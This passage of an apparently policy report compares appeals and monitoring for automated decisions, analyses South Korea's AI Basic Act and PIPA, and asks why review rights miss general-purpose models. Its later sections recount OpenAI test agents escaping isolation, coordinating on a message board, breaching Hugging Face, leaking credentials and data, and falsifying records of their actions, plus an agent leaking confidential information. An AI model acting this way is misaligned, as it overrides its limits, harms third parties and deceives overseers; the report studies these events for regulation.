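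The same team repeated the exercise for generative AI in October 2026. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier study. Humans and AI together showed a gain of 0.53 over humans alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of humans or AI alone. The loss figure rests on less data, because only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the pattern was much the same as in the earlier study, even though the AI was much more capable.

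In the 2026 study, people and AI did better together when they divided the work. Only three experiments in the earlier study had assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant. The earlier study found no significant effect from AI explanations, while the 2026 study found that people gained more from AI that explained itself. These findings come from comparing different experiments, so other features of the experiments could explain them.

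Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) draw on Green and the 2024 meta-analysis in *Humanwashing* to argue that the phrase "human in the loop" gives false reassurance. That criticism is fair, but they also infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, which doesn't follow. A better AI is harder for a human and AI together to outperform, so their measured loss relative to the AI alone can grow even while their combined decisions improve.

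The meta-analyses also don't test appeals, in which an applicant can tell the reviewer about the hospital. Nobody could supply a missing fact in the hotel and bird tasks. An appeal is closer to a division of labour, because the reviewer contributes something that the software could not. The experiments count more against relying on a loan officer who sees the same file as the software and must decide whether to overrule it.

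In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn policymakers against adding a human merely to make up for whatever the algorithm does badly. They recommend regulating the human and the software together as one system. Under that approach, it would not be enough for a bank to appoint reviewers. It might also need to test whether they find errors planted in sample files.

### A worked example

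Real figures on appeals are lacking, but a calculation can still show what the comparison depends on. Suppose that a bank's software decides 100,000 loan applications. **Every figure in this list is an assumption:**

- The software refuses 40,000 applicants and gets 5% of all its decisions wrong. These 5,000 errors consist of 3,000 wrong refusals and 2,000 wrong approvals.
- 5% of refused applicants appeal, whether or not the refusal was wrong.
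- A reviewer recognizes and reverses half of the wrong refusals they see, and never reverses a correct one.
- The bank's monitoring staff check 2,000 refusals at random and are exactly as good as the reviewers.
- A single fault, which makes the software misread the income of self-employed people, causes 1,200 of the wrong refusals.

Refused applicants file 2,000 appeals, a rate of 5%, but only 150 come from people the bank should have accepted. Reviewers reverse half of those 150 refusals, so appeals correct 75 of the wrong refusals, or 2.5%.

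The random check does no better at first. It covers the same number of files, which include 150 wrong refusals on average, and leads to 75 corrections. But about 30 of those 75 involve self-employed applicants, which should be enough for the monitoring staff to suspect a common cause. If the bank then fixes the fault and reruns the affected applications, it corrects another 1,170 wrong refusals.

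| | Appeals | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals examined | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong refusals among them | 150 | 150 |
| Corrected individually | 75 | 75 |
| Corrected by fixing the shared fault | 0 | 1,170 |
| Total corrected | 75 | 1,245 |
| Share of all 3,000 wrong refusals | 2.5% | 41.5% |

For appeals to correct as many cases individually, 83% of the wrongly refused applicants would have to appeal.

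The result depends heavily on the shared fault. If all 3,000 wrong refusals had separate causes, monitoring would correct 75, the same as appeals. Appeals would correct more errors if people could tell that the bank had wrongly refused them. For example, if 20% of wrongly refused applicants appealed but only 2% of the others did, the bank would receive 1,340 appeals and correct 300 errors. A random check of 1,340 files would correct about 50. This is a good argument for explanations, which help people judge whether an appeal is worthwhile.

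Both approaches work less well when reviewers miss errors. If reviewers recognized only one wrong refusal in ten, each approach would correct 15 individual errors. About six of those would involve self-employed applicants, few enough that the monitoring staff could easily dismiss them as bad luck.

The 2,000 wrong approvals don't appear in the table because people rarely appeal against an approval. The bank will learn about many of them from missed payments. It gets no such information about people it refused, so deciding which refusals were wrong would be much harder in practice than in the calculation.

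The figure for monitoring also rests on the favorable assumption that the bank reopens old cases. A duty to monitor and suspend, such as the one in Article 26 of the AI Act, doesn't expressly require that. A bank that only repaired the software would spare about 1,200 people in the next 100,000 applications, but most of those it had already refused would get nothing.

### Rivals, substitutes or complements

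The appeals in the example contained the same evidence of a fault as the random check, since about 30 of the 75 successful ones would also have come from self-employed people. Their effect is limited because Article 22 requires the bank to deal with each person's case but not to look for others like it. A law could close much of the gap by making operators analyse successful appeals and reopen similar cases. The GDPR's impact assessments are a possible starting point. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* presents them as a link between individual rights and systemic regulation.

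Appeals and monitoring can replace each other only for errors with a common cause. Good monitoring makes most appeals against such errors unnecessary, and enough appeals could reveal the fault to a bank that wasn't monitoring. Monitoring can't replace an appeal in the hospital case, because only the applicant knows about the hospital, and appeals can't replace monitoring for the overcharged district, because an individual borrower can't see the district's rates.

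The right and the duty can still conflict. Kaminski expects individual rights and systemic regulation to be in tension at times, and one example is the token reviewer, whose presence can take a decision outside Article 22. The two also compete for staff, because a bank that assigns its best people to appeals has fewer to look for patterns in its decisions. But these are mostly problems of drafting and money, and on the whole the two complement each other where software makes decisions about people. A country that enacted only the operator's duty would probably prevent more wrong refusals than one that enacted only the right, provided that someone outside the bank checked its work. However, the applicant who had been in hospital would have no way to make the bank consider their explanation under the duty alone.

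## How does South Korea combine explanation rights with operator duties?

South Korea covers the two conceptions in separate statutes. The AI Basic Act, in force with its Enforcement Decree since 22 January 2026, places duties on businesses that develop or supply AI. The right to question an automated decision comes from the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), an older law that binds whoever makes the decision. The AI Basic Act mentions explanations for people affected by AI only in its general principles, and it makes nobody responsible for giving them.

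양 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, describes the act as combining the European concern for fundamental rights with the American emphasis on promoting industry, with more weight on industry. The act is also unfinished in places. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, says the chair of the last committee to examine the bill wanted to pass it first and fix any gaps by amendment. Park, a law professor who also works for the presidential council on AI strategy, wants lighter regulation than the EU's.

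Eichen, in *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, sorts the regulatory part of the act into three tracks.

| Track | Which AI | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Article 31) | Generative AI and high-impact AI | Tell users in advance that a product runs on such AI; label what generative AI produces |
| Safety (Article 32) | AI trained with at least 10^26 computing operations that also passes two further tests | Assess and mitigate risks, respond to safety incidents, report to the Ministry of Science and ICT |
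| High-impact AI (Articles 33 to 35) | AI that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights, in listed fields | Check whether the AI is high-impact, take five kinds of safety measure, try to assess the effect on people's rights |

### Which AI is high-impact

CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the act, lists fields such as drinking water, medical devices, transport and the assessment of schoolchildren. The list also includes evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments". That wording seems to cover software that rejects borrowers or job applicants.

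The ministry reads the list more narrowly. Park reports that the ministry's guideline covers hiring only when it is fully automated, and covers certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects. The decree also exempts self-driving cars, nuclear plants and digital medical products from some or all of the duties if they comply with their own sector's safety laws. The ministry has acknowledged that few uses currently qualify apart from cars that can drive without human help in set conditions.

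A supplier has to check for itself whether its AI is high-impact. If it is unsure, it can ask the ministry, and the draft decree gave the ministry 30 days to answer, according to The Asia Business Daily.

### Whom the duties protect

The act regulates two kinds of operator. A development operator develops AI and provides it to others, while a utilization operator uses that AI to provide its own product or service. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a note by a Korean law firm, gives OpenAI and the search company Naver as examples of development operators. Its example of a utilization operator is Wrtn Technologies, which offers a writing service built on AI models. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) warns that these categories don't match the EU's "provider" and "deployer".

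The mismatch matters most for a business that buys AI and applies it to other people. In the EU, an employer that screens applicants with purchased software is a deployer and has duties towards them. The Korean ministry treats the same employer as a "user", someone who receives an AI product or service. The applicant is an "affected person", a separate category in the act. Most duties in the act are owed to users, so the software vendor has to protect and inform the employer. The main exception is the impact assessment in Article 35, which concerns people's fundamental rights generally.

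Park thinks this is a mistake about how safety regulation works. Environmental law protects everyone whom a dangerous product might harm, including people who never bought it. Park traces the mistake partly to the origins of the ministry's AI division, which grew out of a telecommunications regulator. Telecoms law rightly protects subscribers, including businesses, from a powerful carrier. A hospital or large employer that buys AI is usually in a stronger position and can protect itself through the contract.

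Park disputes the ministry's reading, arguing that "utilization operator" more naturally means a deployer and that the guidelines don't bind the courts. If a court agreed, the employer would have duties under the act. It would still be unclear whether an applicant who takes an AI interview "receives" an AI service and so counts as a user.

### The five duties in Article 34

An operator that provides high-impact AI must manage its risks, explain it, protect its users, provide for human management and supervision, and document these measures. The Ministry of Science and ICT describes these duties in more detail in a non-binding guideline, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*.

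For *risk management*, an operator needs a written plan and an organization to carry it out. Existing staff can do the work, though the guideline recommends keeping them independent of the development team. The guideline's sample document scores each risk by adding its severity and likelihood, each rated from one to five. A total of nine or ten is critical, and five or six is low. The most severe disaster, if rated least likely, would therefore score six and count as a low risk. That may be tolerable for a parts inspection system, the sample's main example, but it would be a poor way to assess the failure of a water plant.

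An operator must have a plan to explain the AI's final results and the main criteria behind them, and to outline the training data, as far as technically feasible. Under the ministry's accompanying notification, operators decide what users need to know. The guideline suggests giving individual explanations for any result that has a real effect on someone's rights, and only general information about minor outputs.

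*User protection* covers secure data, testing, monitoring, feedback and compensation. Under the guideline, a utilization operator should also have a procedure for objections, in which a human expert might re-examine the decision or explain it from the system's logs. This is close to a right to contest, but it belongs to the user. On the ministry's reading, the employer could therefore object to the vendor about a score, but the applicant could not.

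The guideline tries to soften this by distinguishing users whom the AI directly affects from users whom it doesn't. If a nuclear plant uses AI, for example, a failure would mostly harm the public, so the protection plan should take account of affected persons. Job applicants are also affected persons when an employer uses AI. Park points out that the act doesn't support this extension, which leaves suppliers unsure whether to follow the act's wording or its purpose.

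The documentation duty is the most specific. Operators must keep evidence of their measures for five years and publish the main contents of their plans, except for trade secrets. They must also publish the name and contact details of the people who supervise the AI, as Shin & Kim note, so an outsider who sees a high-impact system going wrong would at least know whom to contact.

The decree lets a utilization operator rely on the measures its supplier has already taken for risk management, explanation and user protection, as long as the operator doesn't significantly change how the system functions. This exemption doesn't cover human supervision, so the operator would apparently still need a supervisor of its own.

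### What the human supervisor must be able to do

Article 34 requires human management and supervision but does not describe either. The decree adds only the duty to publish the supervisors' names and contact details. Everything about stopping the AI comes from less authoritative texts.

The most demanding operator duties are in Article 7 of the ministry's notification, which Park's comparison still labels a draft. During development, operators must set criteria for when a human can intervene and provide a way for people to stop the AI immediately or change how it works, "such as an emergency stop function". During operation, they must plan regular inspections and train people to understand the AI's abilities. But under Article 34(2), the minister may only recommend that operators comply with the notification.

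The guideline is weaker still, because operators must provide error detection and a way for people to check and correct results, but only "may consider" a function for stopping the AI immediately. In its answers to common questions, the ministry explains that supervision depends on someone having clear authority to intervene immediately and clear criteria for doing so. Operators needn't watch the system 24 hours a day or hire safety specialists. The self-assessment checklist also covers whether a utilization operator can pause or restart the AI or disable particular functions.

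Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* said the draft package required operators to deploy "interruption and rollback mechanisms". The notification still includes interruption, but only as a recommendation, and the guideline mentions rollback to an earlier version of the model only as an example in the sample document. Baker Botts may have been paraphrasing the draft rather than translating it, so the ministry didn't necessarily drop a requirement. Neither the act nor the decree requires a rollback function.

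The sample document shows more concretely what the ministry intends. A person intervenes when the AI's confidence in a result is below the operator's minimum (for example, 85% when the minimum is 95%), or before a financial transaction worth more than 1 billion won. A system about to approve or refuse a loan might put the case in a queue for a senior manager and pause until a human expert approves the result. These checks mostly apply to individual decisions, so they would do little to reveal a wider pattern of errors.

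None of these texts clearly states when a supervisor must use the stop function. The guideline's section on monitoring cites Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, which requires a deployer to suspend a dangerous system, but the guideline itself instructs operators only to set limits on what the system may do and to prepare procedures for responding to problems. South Korea encourages a shutdown capability for high-impact AI but has no equivalent of the EU's duty to suspend.

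It is also unclear who could press the stop button. The guideline addresses the developer and the utilization operator, which on the ministry's reading means the companies that supply the system. Park objects that these companies may have no practical way to intervene once an employer or hospital runs the software on its own computers. The EU avoids this problem by requiring the provider to build the stop function and the deployer to assign people to operate it. In Korea, a vendor could supply a stop button to an employer that has no duty under the AI Basic Act to assign anyone to use it.

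### An explanation in principle and a right in data protection law

Article 3 of the AI Basic Act provides that affected persons should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI system's final result, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. This is the Act's only passage on explanations that mentions affected persons, and it might have been the Korean counterpart of Article 86 of the EU's AI Act if it had been placed elsewhere in the Act.

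The explanation principle in Article 3 is hard to read as an enforceable claim. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's official contents list (2026) gives the article's heading as "Basic principles and the State's responsibilities". The article sets no deadline, provides no remedy and names no one who has to explain, and the act has no fine for breaching it. A court could still use the principle to interpret the explanation duty in Article 34, which might help persuade it that "user protection" should extend to the people users make decisions about. But an applicant who cited only Article 3 probably couldn't force an employer to explain its decision.

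Article 37-2 of PIPA, in force since March 2024, gives people rights over decisions that fully automated systems make about them by processing personal information. They can refuse a decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. The controller must then stop applying the decision or have a human process the case again, unless it has a legitimate reason not to. People can also ask for an explanation, or submit further information and ask the controller to consider taking it into account. Controllers must publish the criteria and procedures they use for automated decisions, so people can tell whether software was involved.

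The right to refuse does not apply if the decision rests on the person's consent, a legal requirement, or the need to make or perform a contract, but the person can still ask for an explanation. Like the EU, Korea allows automated decisions for contracts, but its safeguards are less definite. PIPA lists reprocessing by a human among the measures a controller might take, and does not clearly guarantee it to someone who only asks for an explanation or review.

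The ministry's guideline similarly describes PIPA as giving people substantive rights to refuse a decision or demand human involvement, and the AI Basic Act as obliging operators to explain. It also mentions Article 36-2 of the Credit Information Act, which lets people ask for an explanation of an automated credit assessment and object to it. A refused borrower therefore has a more specific law to use than a rejected job applicant does.

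### One rejected job application

Suppose an employer in Seoul buys video interview software from a vendor. The software rejects an applicant before any recruiter looks at the file, partly because the applicant was out of work for a year. The applicant spent that year recovering from an accident.

Because the hiring is fully automated, the software is high-impact. On the ministry's reading of the AI Basic Act, the vendor must manage the risks, prepare an explanation plan, arrange for human supervision and tell the employer that the product runs on AI. The employer is a user and has none of these duties. The applicant is an affected person and has no claim against either company.

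The vendor must also "endeavor" to assess the software's effect on fundamental rights, taking account of people who are vulnerable in relation to AI. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) reports that a proposed amendment to the decree would add jobseekers to that group. A good assessment might reveal that the software counts every gap in employment against applicants, and finding this would help many of them at once. But Park notes that failing to carry out an assessment leads to neither an order nor a fine.

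Under PIPA, the applicant can go directly to the employer. The right to refuse is doubtful, because the employer may answer that it needed to process the data to consider a contract, or that the applicant consented. The applicant can still ask why the software rejected them and submit an account of the accident. The employer must consider whether it can take the new information into account, and might then have a recruiter look at the application.

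| | AI Basic Act | PIPA, Article 37-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The vendor | The employer |
| What triggers it | Supplying high-impact AI | A request about a fully automated decision |
| What the applicant can demand | Nothing directly | An explanation and consideration of new information; reprocessing by a human if the right to refuse applies |
| What might help other applicants | Risk management and an impact assessment | Published criteria for automated decisions |
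| If a recruiter makes the final decision | The software is probably not high-impact | The right does not apply |

On paper the two statutes fit together quite well, since the vendor works on the system and the employer answers for the decision. But the applicant may lose the protection of both if the employer adds a recruiter to the process. Having a recruiter merely click "confirm" shouldn't be enough to avoid PIPA, because Korea's privacy regulator looks for substantial human involvement. It probably would be enough if the recruiter read the file, even if they gave the software's score great weight. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would still entitle the applicant to an explanation then.

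Neither statute requires the employer to look for other applicants whom the software has rejected for the same reason. In the EU, monitoring is partly the deployer's job. Korea requires the vendor, not the employer, to monitor the system, even though the employer sees the rejections and the vendor may never see the results. The decree lets a utilization operator ask the developer for information, but here the employer has the useful information.

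### Whether Article 32 reaches loss of control

Article 32 covers some of the most powerful models and does not concern hiring. It applies only to AI that meets all three criteria in the decree: its training took at least 10^26 computing operations, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and its level of risk could broadly and significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. A very large model could fall outside the article if its developer persuaded the ministry that it posed no such risk.

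No Korean model had reached the threshold when Park wrote. Park cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 about 3.8 × 10^26, but warns that such figures are speculative. Larger models released since then may well also qualify. For now, Article 32 applies in practice to American companies. Foreign operators above certain limits on revenue or users must appoint a representative in Korea, which gives the ministry someone to contact.

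The operator of a covered model must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's lifecycle. It must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. The article doesn't mention loss of control, a shutdown capability or a duty to halt. It can still cover loss of control, because a model that resisted being switched off would be a risk the operator had to mitigate. Park describes the ministry's guideline on these duties as rigorous but broad and ambiguous.

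In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a binding notification that would add detail. According to the consultation response from BSA (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, the draft would require operators to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning about it. Within 7 days of that report they would have to describe their initial response, and within 15 days the cause, the damage, how they had removed any remaining risk and how they would prevent a recurrence.

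These deadlines could put real pressure on a developer, but the draft defines an incident in terms of harm. A failure of the AI must cause a "risk" to materialize or seriously harm public safety. The draft defines "risk" as the possibility and severity of harm to life, physical safety or basic rights. The OpenAI agent that reached the internet in September kept running for about two and a half hours. If nobody's safety or rights suffered, OpenAI could argue that no incident had occurred. The ministry could reply that the escape itself made harm more likely. BSA complains that the wording is vague enough to cover even minor errors.

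It is also unclear whether Article 32 applies if a developer loses control of a model before release. A development operator is someone who both develops AI and provides it. A company that already sells other models in Korea would be an operator, and the duty to manage risks throughout a model's lifecycle suggests that the article covers testing. But the developer could argue that it doesn't yet apply to a model that nobody outside the company can use.

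The requirement closest to a duty to stop is the one to remove any remaining risk after an incident. If a model had copied itself to an outside server, or if staff couldn't prevent it from repeating the incident, the developer might have to switch it off to comply, though no rule would expressly require this. The final report would be due two weeks later, but the draft, as BSA describes it, would set no deadline for stopping the model.

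BSA also objects that a company could take on all these duties if it substantially modifies a model and brings it within the article's scope, even if it knows little about the original training. It proposes limiting such a company's responsibility to the risks its changes create. That seems fair for risks from training data the company has never seen. But if control is lost, the company running the modified model may be the only one able to stop it, so its duty to respond shouldn't depend on who caused the problem.

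### Orders, fines and the grace period

The largest fine under the act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry can impose it on an operator that fails to tell users in advance about generative or high-impact AI, fails to appoint a required local representative, or disobeys a ministry order. For a breach of Article 32 or 34, the ministry must first investigate and order the operator to stop or correct the violation, and can fine the operator only for disobeying that order.

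That order gives the state some power to intervene, but only when an operator violates the act, not whenever a system is dangerous. An operator with a sound risk plan and a supervisor who had a working stop button might be complying even while its system behaved badly. The ministry would then have to show that the plan was inadequate or that the operator hadn't followed it. An order would affect a large developer almost entirely through the changes it required, since a $20,000 fine is trivial beside the EU's maximum of at least €15 million for general-purpose models.

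Even this modest system is mostly on hold. Digital Today reports that the government has deferred fines for at least a year, until January 2027 or later, and plans to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as fatal accidents or human rights violations. Because orders follow investigations, this limits orders too. There seem to be no published orders or fines under the act, so nobody yet knows how strictly the ministry will interpret the duty of human supervision.

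None of this affects PIPA. The privacy regulator enforces Article 37-2 separately, so the rejected applicant can already use the right.

### Too narrow or too burdensome

*S. Korea* (Lee, 2025) reports that some critics called the draft decree "effectively unregulated", while others called it "detrimental to competitiveness". Both complaints have some basis, because the act is broadly worded but has a narrow practical effect.

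The lawyers' group Minbyun and several digital rights organizations wanted rules closer to the EU's, including bans on certain uses of AI, which the Korean act lacks. When the act took effect, they said it disregarded citizens' safety and human rights. The National Human Rights Commission had earlier warned against postponing the act, and in December 2025 it asked the ministry to strengthen the decree's protection of human dignity. The hiring case supports the groups' complaint, since the person most affected has no direct claim under the AI Basic Act.

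Industry groups mainly object to uncertainty. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the US technology policy institute ITIF, criticizes broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers" that could direct oversight at the wrong targets. CCIA (2025), a trade association, asked the ministry to separate developers' duties from deployers' and to reserve the word "user" for the final recipient of an AI product. A member of the National Assembly proposed delaying the act by three years, but the bill failed to win enough support in committee.

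The ministry replies that the act is a tool for managing risk and imposes only the minimum necessary regulation. It notes that few uses are currently high-impact and presents the rules as preparation for future risks. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the act will crush Korean industry, particularly while fines are suspended, but a weak answer to the rights groups' concerns, because narrower coverage protects fewer people and automated hiring is already a risk.

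The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest, and neither sees much value in a rule that makes a small vendor protect a large employer. The presidential council has told the ministry to prepare amendments that would protect the "affected person" instead of the "user" and clarify the roles of developers, distributors and deployers. In March 2026 the ministry set up a group of academics, businesses and civil society organizations to work on reform. BSA, a member of the group, wants the ministry to postpone the notification on Article 32 until the group has finished.

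Changing one word would not be enough, because if the vendor had to protect applicants while the employer remained exempt, the duty would fall on a company that never meets them. Park would have deployers assess the effects on people, perhaps starting with public bodies. But Park would also remove real-time human oversight from the act and leave it to laws for particular sectors, except that developers would have to build the necessary functions into safety-critical systems. Under that proposal, a rejected applicant would still depend mainly on PIPA, and the AI Basic Act would not require an employer to notice that its software was making the same mistake hundreds of times.

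## Why does a right to human review not reach general-purpose and frontier models?

The rejected applicant in Seoul could ask the employer about its decision. People harmed by a general-purpose model, or by an agent built on one, often have no decision to ask about and nobody to ask. The model's developer has made no decision about them, and they may not know that a model was involved.

A right to contest a decision normally requires five things: a decision, an identifiable person it concerns, a significant effect on that person, a body that must answer for the decision, and a chance to correct the outcome afterwards. The first three are among the tests a refused borrower must meet under Article 22 of the GDPR. The other two follow from the remedy, since someone must carry out the review and be able to change the outcome.

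### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including a research model it didn't plan to release. During the tests, agents running on these models broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats the attack as evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

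In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent must use a software weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but they got around both restrictions and set up a shared message board. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

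METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, while a few refused.

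| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people outside OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Nothing |
| 8 July | Agents in the new tests set up a message board again | Nothing |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face, which then cut off their access | Hugging Face knew of an intrusion but not who was behind it |
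| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | AI agents were responsible, but nobody knew which model they used |
| 19 and 20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents and then to the link with Hugging Face | Nothing new until OpenAI notified Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement | The agents were OpenAI's |

OpenAI has software that monitors its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but OpenAI wasn't running it during these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

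METR's account has limits. Two of its employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in its report.

### A decision about an identifiable person

A company doesn't decide anything about an individual by training and releasing a general-purpose model, and the model usually doesn't either when it answers a question or drafts a letter. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that Article 22 is about decisions, so it doesn't cover text that merely changes what people think. If a chatbot persuades someone to change their vote, the voter makes the only decision. The paper cites an experiment in which GPT-4 outperformed human persuaders in 64.4% of cases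 when it could tailor its arguments to the individual.

Agents are harder to classify because they choose between actions. An agent that closes a customer's account has surely made a decision about that customer. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, takes this view in its report on agents, *Data protection and privacy risks*, and considers that people can contest an agent's significant decisions about them like any other automated decision.

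The agents in July made thousands of choices, such as which servers to enter, but none was a decision about a person's application, account or entitlement. OpenAI's staff made the most important decisions when they chose to run the tests with reduced safeguards and resumed testing within days of an outage that the agents had caused on 4 July. A right to have a human reconsider a machine's decision would not help anyone challenge those decisions, because humans made them.

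A general-purpose model's training data contain information about a great many identifiable people. These people have rights over that information, such as the right to have it corrected, but they have no decision to contest.

The main victim in July was a company, and the GDPR doesn't protect companies. Elastic, a software company that analysed the attack, reports that according to Hugging Face's later timeline, the agents accessed no customer content except solutions to hacking exercises in five datasets. Those files probably contain very little personal information. The most likely individual claimants were users whose login credentials were already exposed on the internet, because the agents found 14 working credentials and shared them on the board. Those users may have had a complaint about the misuse of their data, but again there was no decision to review. South Africa's rule also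 covers companies, but Hugging Face could have used it only against a decision based on a profile of the company.

### A significant effect and a responsible body

General-purpose models can cause harm that is too small for any one person to contest. *Beyond Accuracy* mentions a report that ChatGPT recommended a nutrition programme, with a link to buy it, during a conversation about sushi. One unwanted suggestion harms a person far less than a refused mortgage, but millions of them could distort a market. The paper argues that Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover such diffuse harm, and that the regulation's impact assessments only partly fill the gap because they too focus on risks to individuals.

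The attack significantly affected Hugging Face, but the company had no right to human review. It rebuilt the compromised machines, hired outside specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its users might have had such a right, but the attack affected them little. The company advised them to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity, an inconvenience that hardly counts as a "similarly significant" effect.

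It can also be hard to tell who should be responsible for a general-purpose model, because one company may train it, another may build a product on it and a third may use the product. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem. The developer of a powerful model has duties throughout the model's life but rarely sees the harm that arises in a particular use. The companies closer to that harm have duties over data that apply mostly before they start using the system. But in the ICO's view, an organization can't avoid responsibility by blaming its agent.

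OpenAI was the only company responsible in July, since it had built the models and was running them. But on 16 July Hugging Face still didn't know whose model it was, and OpenAI didn't make the connection until 20 July. Anyone who wanted a review during those days would have had nowhere to send the request.

It is also legally unclear whether OpenAI was the "controller" of the data its agents took, because it never chose to collect that data. The ICO's approach suggests OpenAI would be responsible anyway. That seems right, because otherwise a company could escape its duties by losing control of its agent.

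### A review afterwards

If a bank reverses a refusal, the applicant gets the loan. A reviewer could not have given Hugging Face a comparable remedy, because some of the agents copied private test data into a public dataset, and a later ruling cannot make those data secret again.

Ordinary business agents cause the same problem. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a startup's agent that in 2025 revealed confidential information about a possible acquisition to an outsider, then sent an apology that nobody had approved. A human reviewer could have done little beyond agreeing that the disclosure was a mistake.

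A person outside the company also can't act quickly enough, even if they somehow hear about a problem while it is happening. The agents attacked Hugging Face for about three days, whereas the GDPR gives a business a month to answer a request. OpenAI has since told staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

A reviewer would also struggle to establish the facts, whereas a loan officer reviewing a refusal can normally assume that the file is genuine. METR's team used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. The transcripts were so long that the team relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. At least 96 transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. The falsifications METR found were small tests,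 but it couldn't rule out others.

Human review is still possible when an agent makes an ordinary decision about someone, though it may be harder than with older software. In an example from the ICO, a lettings company uses an agent to judge whether a prospective tenant is reliable. A future agent might combine a vast number of sources with its own inferences, so the company may be unable to trace an error. But someone at the company could still ignore the agent's assessment and read the tenant's references.

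### Where the right does apply

The lettings example shows that a right to contest decisions can cover some uses of a general-purpose model. An employer might buy a service that uses a language model to rate applicants from one to ten, and reject everyone below six. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a score is itself a decision if the business receiving it draws strongly on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that the ruling brings many AI scoring services within Article 22, even where a person elsewhere nominally makes the decision. A rejected applicant would therefore have a good argument for human review even if a recruiter signed the rejection.

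The argument is weaker if the recruiter pastes CVs into a chatbot and asks for a rating. Unlike in SCHUFA, no separate company supplies the score, so the applicant might have to show that the recruiter's own part in the decision was a formality.

An employer couldn't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by complying with the AI Act's oversight rules. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a decision can still count as automated even if the provider and deployer have made the overseer aware of automation bias. It also suggests that the provider and deployer may be joint controllers, in which case the applicant could bring the claim against either. That would let the applicant reach the company that sells the scoring service, but not necessarily the developer of the underlying model.

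Some job applicants already have a right to human review without knowing it. According to the legal publisher Chambers, the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, often without realizing it. Compliance with existing UK law would protect those applicants without new legislation.

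Applicants would also need usable evidence. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that software-generated explanations alone don't satisfy the right to contest. It points to predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models produce different results for the same person. Even a single language model can give the same CV different scores, so an applicant who learned that theirs had received a four and then a seven would have a strong case. But winning it wouldn't oblige the developer to fix the model for other employers.

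### Regulators' action against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Data protection law reaches general-purpose and frontier models, but not through the right to human review. Data protection authorities have used it to restrict whole general-purpose services.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. On 30 March 2023 it ordered a temporary limit on OpenAI's processing of personal data through ChatGPT in Italy. The order was against OpenAI as the controller of the data (Liguori and Foco 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*). According to La Voce di New York (2023), OpenAI had not told users and others that it was collecting their data, and it had no legal basis for collecting personal data en masse to train its models. ChatGPT had also suffered a data breach ten days before the order. In April the Garante offered to suspend the limit if OpenAI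 met its conditions on notices, legal basis and the rights of both users and non-users by 30 April (Garante, *ChatGPT*, press release). OpenAI restored the service in Italy at the end of that month.

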